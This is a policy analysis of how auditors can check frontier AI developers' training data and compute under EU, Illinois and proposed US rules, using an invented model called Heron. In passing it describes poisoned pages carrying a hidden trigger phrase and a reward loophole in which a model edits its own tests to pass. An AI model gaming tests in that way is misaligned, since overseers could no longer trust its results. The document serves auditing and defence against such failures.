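In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish a summary of training content began to apply to new models, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 metrics. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it trained on public data, Microsoft had answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to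 personal information". The graders worked from the published documents, so a high score shows that a developer completed the form well, but not whether its answers are true.

Many more companies have since published summaries. The AI Act's enforcement powers took effect in August, and within weeks the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies without detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong), listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one and lacked it. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the summaries the lab had found by August, reported that no company had named the websites it crawled.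 Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists categories, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", where the template asks for domain names. The template also asks whether the developer has licensing agreements with rights holders, and offers the boxes "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

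OpenAI also says that its crawling period for GPT-6 Astra began in approximately March 2013, but its California document says that its data collection began in about 2018. Both could be true if the earlier date refers to pages that somebody else collected on its behalf. The public has no way to settle the question, but an auditor could do so from the crawler's logs.

### From a manifest to the whole corpus

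Heron's manifest would have 100 rows: 42 public datasets, 24 monthly crawls, 12 licensed collections, 6 batches of conversations and 16 sets of synthetic data. An auditor who read it would notice the pirated books quickly, because their row would have an odd origin and no licence. The manifest would also give the Common Crawl versions that public summaries omit, but it wouldn't reveal the other four faults, which are inside datasets that look normal.

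For those, the auditor has to see some of the text. Random samples work well for content that is common in the corpus. If an auditor draws 10,000 of Heron's 20 billion documents and finds personal details in 100 of them, then about 1% of the corpus contains such details, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Sampling is likely to miss rare content. The same draw has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of the 2,000 virology papers, and finding none would show only that the corpus probably contains fewer than six million such papers.

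A manifest makes sampling much more effective. Suppose the 2,000 papers are all in a dataset of 10 million scientific articles. If the auditor draws all 10,000 documents from that dataset, the sample will include about two of the papers on average, and at least one 86% of the time.

A right to search suits an auditor who knows what to look for. A computer can search the corpus for each of the 500 test questions and report how many it found. But the company would see the questions and might train on them next time. The auditor can reduce this risk by sending hashes of short phrases instead. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of text that is hard to turn back into the text. The company's computer hashes every phrase in the corpus and looks for matches. This finds only exact copies, so it would miss translated or reworded questions.

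Searching for the 100,000 opted-out conversations is harder. The auditor could look for the users' account numbers, but if the company removed those numbers to protect privacy, as it probably should have, the auditor loses the simplest way to check that the company respected the opt-outs. The auditor then has to rely on process records from the day the company assembled the dataset.

Lawmakers have considered giving copyright owners a version of the search right. Under the February 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), owners could sue a developer for at least $1,000 per violation if it failed to give them a list of materials.

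An auditor gains less than one might expect from holding the whole corpus. At four bytes per token, Heron's text takes up 80 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, but a person would need more than 100,000 years to read it. The auditor would have to sort the documents automatically with a program called a classifier. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would produce 20 million false alarms, and the 2,000 virology papers would be hard to find among them. The planted pages are the strongest argument for full access. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't search for it, but could search the whole corpus for groups of suspiciously similar pages.

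Even that analysis can run on the company's premises. If the company can be trusted to run the auditor's software, a manifest and the right to sample and search the data provide most of the benefit of a copy without its main danger, that somebody else could train on it.

### Data that is hard to classify

Synthetic data can make it hard to tell where material came from. Suppose Heron's predecessor trained on the pirated books and then generated 1.5 trillion tokens for Heron's training data. That data could include passages from the books even if Heron's own developer had deleted the originals. AB 2013 requires only a statement of whether the developer used synthetic data. The Commission requires a company to name the general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and link to their summaries. For other models, the company must describe their training data, if known, where this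 is needed to stop companies from avoiding the template's other requirements.

The other 0.5 trillion synthetic tokens came from a different company's model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the Commission wants companies to be able to find out when someone has distilled their models. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data. In the box for other models, it mentions "third-party models" without naming them. An auditor can't reliably tell from the text which model wrote it, so invoices and account logs are better evidence. The template's synthetic section covers only data that the company made or commissioned, so chatbot text that Heron's crawler happened to pick up from the web counts as ordinary web pages.

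What a developer discloses about user conversations can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The template has one question about user interactions with "the AI model" and another about the company's other products and services. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, explaining that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI probably read "the AI model" as GPT-6 Astra itself, which nobody outside the company had used yet. The first answer alone could lead a reader to think that OpenAI doesn't use user conversations for training.

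An auditor would also need the date of each batch of conversations to know which consent rule applied. In September 2025, Claude.ai began using conversations for training unless users object, having previously required their consent, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

In reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious what counts as training data. Suppose Heron was trained on 50,000 tasks, each with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and attempted each task 1,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. The instructions total 100 million tokens and the attempts 500 billion. A company could report either figure, though the second is 5,000 times the first. Neither includes the program that scored the attempts, which probably influenced Heron more than the instructions did. The EU template puts human-made data for reinforcement learning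 under "other sources". OpenAI writes in that section that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped with data representing office work.

Data that a company collected and then removed is easy to overlook. Heron's developer gathered 30 trillion tokens and discarded 10 trillion, which the Commission doesn't count because it measures size after filtering. But a copyright claim may concern the copying itself, whether or not the company trained on the copy. An auditor also needs to see some of the discarded data to check whether the filter works and whether it removes useful material by mistake. This data is risky to share because it concentrates the most dangerous biology in the corpus, so auditors should inspect it on site and take no copies.

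### Training methods

Disclosure of training methods can also vary in detail. A developer that writes "we use reinforcement learning with human and automatic feedback" gives an auditor nothing to check. Suppose Heron earns a point whenever its code passes the tests in a programming task, and it can edit the tests. A written description of the reward wouldn't reveal the loophole, but the scoring program and a record of the attempts would. If 3% of the tasks have such a loophole, an auditor who examines 100 tasks at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Competitors would probably value the scoring programs as much as any dataset, which is another reason to show auditors a sample on site.

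Filtering rules are easier to test than to describe. The EU template requires only a general description of measures against illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Information about dangerous biology is mostly legal to publish, so the template has no field for Heron's biology filter. Even for illegal content, the answers can lack detail. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so it is unclear whether it used them for this model. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

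An auditor could run Heron's filter on 1,000 papers that experts have already judged dangerous. If it removes 870, it misses 13%, and the company has to explain why that is acceptable. The auditor can do this without taking away the keyword list, which would help anyone who wanted to find dangerous papers or get their own past the filter.

AI models now do some of this work, including writing training code, generating and filtering data, and grading the next model's answers. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would give the US government more information about this work while Jay Clayton's task force shapes the government's relationship with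 developers.

The usefulness of a disclosure requirement would depend heavily on the level of detail. If Heron's developer reported that AI wrote 80% of its training code, an auditor would have little to go on. A log showing, for instance, that the previous model made 12,000 changes to the code and that no person reviewed 400 of them would be more useful, because the auditor could read those 400 changes.

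The main safety reason to want that log is that a flaw in one model could pass to the next. If the company filtered Heron's data with a predecessor that failed to recognise a certain kind of dangerous paper, the data would contain those papers. The EU template would miss this because its synthetic-data section includes models that write training text or give feedback during reinforcement learning, but excludes models that clean or label data.

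### Checking that the data shown is the data used

Everything so far depends on the company showing the auditor the data it really trained on. Hashes can help prove this. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-character code that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end changes the code to one that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same code, so the code works as a fingerprint.

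To fingerprint a dataset of four files, A to D, the company hashes each file. It then hashes the codes for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results into one final code, which it gives the auditor before training starts. Later the auditor asks for file C. The company supplies it, with the code for D and the joint code for A and B. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the final code. If the company has changed C, the codes won't match. If Heron's corpus is split into 200,000 files, the auditor can check one of them with 18 codes and without seeing the other files. Checking all of them is also feasible, since a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would get through 80 terabytes in less than a day.

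A matching fingerprint proves that the files haven't changed since the company recorded it. It doesn't prove that the company trained on those files, or only on them. A dishonest developer could fingerprint a clean dataset and train on one containing problematic data.

The most direct way to check a company's account of its training data is to repeat part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during a run. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints, trains from the first on the data the company listed for that stretch, and checks whether the result matches the second. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 10 at random, using about 1% of the original compute. If the company used undeclared data in 300 stretches, the auditor has a 97% chance of catching it. If it did so in only 10, the chance falls to about 10%, and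 the auditor would have to repeat a quarter of the run to raise it to 95%.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed checks that need less computation. Their memorisation test relies on the fact that a model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it. The checker measures how well a checkpoint predicts the text that the developer listed for the preceding stretch of training, and compares this with other checkpoints. If there is no temporary improvement, the developer probably didn't train on that text then. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, which makes it harder to invent a false history that leads to the right weights. The memorisation test is better at exposing text that a developer listed but didn't use than text it used but didn't list, because in the second case the checker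 doesn't have the text to test with.

Repeating a run exactly is also difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences accumulate. If the auditor tolerates small mismatches, a dishonest developer can hide changes within that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer records its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different chip can reproduce the result exactly. The paper tests the method on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, whereas today's commercial models are thousands of times larger.

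Reinforcement learning needs a different procedure because the model writes most of the data during the run, so the company can't fingerprint that data beforehand. The company could fingerprint the tasks and scoring programs before the run starts, then fingerprint the model's attempts each day, including the previous day's fingerprint in each new one.

All these checks depend on records that a company has to make during training. If a law gives auditors a right to existing records but doesn't require companies to create the ones these checks need, auditors may have nothing to verify. Illinois's first audits are due from January 2028. If Heron finished training in 2026 without a fingerprint, one made for the auditor in 2028 would prove only which files the company had in 2028.

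## Training compute: what is counted and how it can be checked

An auditor might want to know a model's training compute to check a published claim, but the figure also determines whether the developer needs an auditor at all. Under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act bill, a company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, while one whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 is not. The developer calculates the figure itself, so if its answer is too low and it has no other model above the threshold, it won't hire an auditor who could find the mistake.

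### Two ways to estimate it

Developers estimate the total because counting operations one by one is impractical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. One starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 such chips running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35% of that peak would perform 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 operations, or about 2.7 × 10^26. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the fourth day and the US threshold on the 34th.

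The share of peak performance that chips reach is the least certain number in the calculation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would raise the result to 3.9 × 10^26. A developer can also mistakenly use the figure that common monitoring tools display, which is the share of time a chip was busy. A chip can be busy all day while reaching only a third of its peak. The peak also depends on the format of the numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission wants all operations to count equally whatever their format. An auditor who assumes the wrong format could therefore get a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

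The other method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model's parameters are essentially its weights. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training algorithm needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. If Heron, the invented model with 20 trillion tokens of training text, had 667 billion parameters, its training would take about 6 × 667 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 8 × 10^25.

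The token count includes repeats. One model in the Commission's examples was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens of text, so the formula uses 10 trillion. The formula also assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token, so entering their total parameter count would overstate the compute.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^26. The US threshold lies inside that range, and neither the Illinois definition nor the federal one allows for a margin of error.

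### What the definitions include

The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, sets the same threshold in almost the same wording, but its list ends with "other substantial modification". According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York also use 10^26, and New York adds a minimum of $100 million in compute costs.

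The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Releasing weights takes almost no computing, so if that definition applies to the threshold, the phrase adds almost nothing to the count, and it might not cover a large extra round of pre-training. The drafters probably meant a big change to the model itself. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for the phrase, which could clear this up. The Illinois Act leaves "material modifications" undefined.

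Whether Heron is a frontier model depends on how a court reads such wording. Pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning, Heron generated 500 billion tokens of attempts and its developer trained it on each attempt seven times, which took about another 1.5 × 10^25. Both definitions plainly count these two stages, and their total, 9.5 × 10^25, is below the threshold. But Heron also trained on 1.5 trillion tokens that its predecessor generated. If the predecessor was the same size as Heron and the developer kept only a fifth of its output, generating all 7.5 trillion tokens took 1 × 10^25 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. If those operations count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and Heron is a frontier model.

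The developer would argue that generating text with Heron's predecessor was a separate job, neither part of the "original training run" nor a modification of anything. The state's Attorney General could reply that "shall include" introduces examples rather than a complete list, and that Heron could not have been trained on the text before it was generated. The Attorney General's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the developer's would be a respectable defence.

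EU law is clearer on synthetic data. A recital of the AI Act counts compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and names synthetic data generation as one of them. The Commission adds that compute used to generate discarded text also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples to get 10 good ones must include the compute for all 100. It exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

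Other items are harder to classify. Suppose Heron's developer abandoned an earlier attempt at the model after 2 × 10^25 operations, training the predecessor took 6 × 10^25, and the developer used 3 × 10^25 to train a coding version of Heron, whose weights it then averaged into the final model. The table compares the US wording, the Commission's guidance and the proposal in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

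| Item | Operations | Illinois Act and FRONTIER Act bill | Commission | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | No explicit rule | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned run | 2 × 10^25 | No explicit rule | Exempt if only people learned from it | Counts |
| Training the predecessor whose outputs Heron learned from | 6 × 10^25 | No explicit rule | Exempt | Counts |
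| Training the merged coding version | 3 × 10^25 | Arguably a "modification" | Counts | Counts |
| Heron's total, with pre-training and reinforcement learning | | 9.5 × 10^25 on the narrowest reading | 1.35 × 10^26 | 2.15 × 10^26 |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier want a broad count because developers can otherwise shift computing to activities that are not counted. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs were part of V3's training data. They also object to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because these leave out discarded branches and count only end-to-end training.

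The argument for a narrower count is that the threshold is meant to indicate what the finished model can do, and an abandoned run adds nothing to that model's weights. This holds for a run that crashed, but it is less convincing when a company trains five versions and keeps the best, because choosing among the five improves the product in the same way as choosing 10 samples out of 100. The Commission exempts computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", and it is debatable whether choosing the best version qualifies.

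Even Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt free resources released by other organisations, because the developer often can't find out what these took to produce. They would also exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, to avoid discouraging it. A developer could label ordinary training as safety work, so they want an itemised report that justifies each exemption and that others can audit. That report would be far more useful to an auditor than the total, because most of the dispute over Heron is about which items to count.

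Illinois and the EU treat companies that modify another developer's model differently. Suppose a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The Illinois count includes the original run, so the start-up's version is above the threshold. It is arguable, though, whether the start-up "trains" a frontier model, and it would be exempt from the audit anyway unless it had large revenues. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

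### Who could contradict the developer

Levi and colleagues point out that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, by bringing a civil action. The office would need a reason to suspect a wrong count before suing over it. An employee might provide that reason, but the Act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineer who runs the training cluster and knows the count best.

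A developer that already has one acknowledged frontier model does have an auditor, and its safety framework has to apply to all its frontier models. If Heron were such a company's second model, the auditor couldn't tell whether the framework should cover it without seeing how the company calculated its figure of 9.5 × 10^25. This is probably the strongest argument that records of every large training run are "reasonably necessary" for an Illinois audit, even though the Act doesn't name them.

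In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. According to PPC Land, the notification must include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. The developer must also keep technical documentation of computing resources and energy consumption, so an official can check one against the other. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand that documentation and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

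The US government used to collect such counts. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters that had fast enough networking and could exceed 10^20 operations a second, a speed that 100,000 of the chips described above would just reach. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, a question the Illinois legislators later settled in their definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the EU, US and UK regimes all relied on companies'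 own figures, with no independent technical check.

### Records an auditor can check

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing the two estimates. Heron's parameters and tokens imply 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, which would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about 26.5 days at 35% of peak. If the logs show 40 days at the same rate, the chips performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the developer would need to explain the other 4 × 10^25. The difference might come from crashes and restarts, extra passes through the data, or a second model.

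Such a comparison needs evidence from more than one source. The figures below are based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Record | What it would show for Heron's pre-training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | 100,000 chips for 26.5 days | The developer produces them |
| Cloud invoices | 64 million chip-hours | Cover one cloud company and miss chips the developer owns |
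| Chip inventory | Capacity for about 1.1 × 10^27 operations a year | Gives the capacity but not its use |
| Power meters | 140 megawatts throughout the run | Other heavy computing looks similar |

Invoices are probably the best starting point because another company writes them for its own billing. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable today. Job logs contain more detail, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't necessarily track the exact compute they use in training. A disclosure rule would therefore also have to require developers to record their training compute.

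Power readings are good for catching large discrepancies. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, and Heron's cluster would use more than 900 times as much. But Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

Cloud companies can also use software that classifies jobs by their pattern of power, memory and network use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training across ten kinds of model when the customer isn't trying to hide anything. That error rate still produces many false alarms if training is rare. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 large jobs were AI training, and the classifier were wrong 5% of the time on training and other jobs alike, it would find 95 of the 100 and also flag 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested the classifier against customers who disguise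 their work.

Repeating part of a training run can test a developer's account of its compute as well as its data. An auditor who repeats a thousandth of Heron's pre-training and counts 8 × 10^22 operations can estimate the total at 8 × 10^25. *OVIG* (2026) describes a way to stop the developer from preparing only the intervals it expects the auditor to pick. After training, the developer publishes one fingerprint for all its checkpoints. The protocol chooses which intervals to repeat only after that, so the developer can't swap in a different checkpoint once it knows which intervals were chosen.

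A dishonest developer could still try to invent an entire false training history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that compute records help guard against this because forging a history also takes compute. If the auditor has accounted for the developer's chips, the developer can use at most the declared run's compute for the forgery.

Cryptography might eventually let auditors check training compute without repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so a developer could in principle prove its training compute and keep its data secret. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer, and the work is at the prototype stage.

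Chips with tamper-resistant metering are also years away. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a developer determined to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and software can access them. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. In practice, auditors will rely on logs, invoices and meters for the first Illinois audits in 2028.

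### Finding a run that nobody declared

Checking a declared training run is easier than showing that no others took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centre operators keep a register of the jobs they run and show that enough of the chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that future chips issue receipts, which a developer could add up to prove that it had trained nothing above the threshold.

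The share of chip-hours an auditor must account for depends on how many chips a company has. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 35% of peak performance, a run of 10^26 operations uses 79 million of them, or 9%, so an auditor has to account for more than 91% of the year's chip-hours to rule out one hidden run at the threshold. With a million chips, the hidden run would use less than 1%, so the largest companies are the hardest to check. A company that rents chips from several clouds needs a register from each. Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which would help when a company's records are incomplete.

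### Whether compute is the right thing to count

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that they ignore computing done after training. A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more computing to produce each one, for example by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A careful definition of training compute can count the computing behind those methods, but not the computing done after training. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, likewise warns that the EU's threshold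 may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

Defenders reply that the threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler called training compute the most suitable metric for that purpose. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can't get test scores until there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and they would use the threshold to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ansari also accepts the threshold as a first screen. The criticism matters even less when the aim is to verify compute itself, as it would be for anyone checking the slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed.

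Regulators also need a way to catch models that a compute threshold misses, and a way to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it doesn't. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill define a frontier model by compute alone, so a highly capable model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition.

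The EU's threshold may now be too low. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

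The FRONTIER Act bill would require a review of its compute threshold at least every two years. Its sponsors tell the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the regulator raise it.

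## United States audit laws and bills: what the auditor may see

The compute total determines whether a developer needs an auditor, but the auditor's access to information depends on legal wording, which differs among the Illinois Act, the federal and New York bills, California's new laws on auditors and the White House accord.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly requires annual audits of large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10 of the Act. Besides covering the company's safety framework, section 10 requires a published report with each new frontier model and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

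That ban may be the auditor's best route to training data. Suppose a developer tells the public that it removed papers on enhancing viruses before training its latest model. Because the claim is about managing catastrophic risk, the auditor has to check whether it is true, and policy documents aren't enough to do that. The auditor could easily justify asking for the filter's settings and a sample of the data that passed through it. The same request would be much harder to justify if the developer had never mentioned its training data, which gives companies a reason to say less.

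The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, or for reasons of cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples include limits on taking notes and on copying or removing documents. The Act does not require the protocols to be reasonable. A ban on notes would inconvenience someone reading a 40-page policy, but it could defeat an audit of training data, because an auditor who checks 10,000 randomly drawn documents for personal details has to record what each one contained. An auditor could argue that unusable access does not count as access, and a court might well agree, but the Act does not settle the question.

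The auditor's report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor looked at training data or compute logs. The auditor doesn't have to list what the developer refused to show. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a general explanation of each redaction, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for the report also get the redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains from freedom-of-information requests, presumably because the drafters expected some to reach officials, perhaps through a lawsuit.

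The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with samples of the training data might cost $1 million or more, so the penalty for skipping a first audit could be no more than the fees saved. The Act lists failing to have an audit performed as a violation but does not separately list refusing an auditor's request. To punish a refusal, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit without the requested material does not meet the Act's requirements.

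Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state agency must look for federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act, including in their audit requirements. A developer that declares it will follow those rules then counts as complying with the Act.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors more access than any other US proposal, and OpenAI supports its provision for licensed auditors. It was still a bill in early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

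The U.S. House of Representatives' text divides developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | What the company must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The compliance audit and an ongoing adequacy assessment |

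Illinois uses only a revenue test, with a threshold of $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A laboratory that sells nothing would need neither audit, however much it spent, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue.

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois wording, with two important differences. First, the auditor would get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information, as far as the audit reasonably needs them, while Illinois mentions only materials. Access to personnel would let an auditor question the engineers who built a dataset. Access to systems would help with both training data and compute, because an auditor has to search the data on the company's machines and may want to read the original job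 logs instead of a spreadsheet that the company prepared.

The other difference, which favours the developer, is that the federal audit would check compliance only with the company's own framework, so the auditor couldn't use a ban on misleading public statements to justify a request. If the framework didn't mention training data, the auditor would have little basis for requesting it. The developer could also impose the same kinds of restriction as in Illinois, and again they wouldn't have to be reasonable.

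The penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that refused access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court for an injunction. An injunction would probably help an auditor more than a fine, because the court could order the company to hand over the records.

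The bill is inconsistent about which version of the audit report the government would receive. One clause would require the developer to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce a redacted copy. Another would require an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions, and the developer would have to publish the audit report.

### The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequacy to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Almost any fact about what a model can do is relevant to that comparison, so an IVO could justify more requests than a compliance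 auditor could.

The access clause is also stronger, because the company would have to provide unredacted information on request for "ongoing monitoring" as well as for the periodic assessments. An IVO could ask about a training run while it was happening. The assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally.

The developer could impose only reasonable restrictions that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A complete ban on notes would be hard to defend under that wording, because letting assessors take notes on a laptop that stays in the building would protect the company's secrets equally well. The clause omits the other grounds for restriction that the compliance audit allows, such as cybersecurity and national security, so a company that wanted to keep a foreign assessor away from its data would presumably have to rely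 on export-control law.

The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which it would send to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought strict editorial control over their evaluators in October. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. An official who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

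The government could also demand the unredacted report and its "supporting materials". A developer's lawyers would probably object most to this. If the IVO kept samples of training data or a log of failed runs in its files, federal officials could read them. The bill exempts these materials from freedom-of-information requests, but that doesn't stop the government from using them against the company.

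An IVO would report at least every six months. After each report, the company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on it. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether somebody else would reach the same findings.

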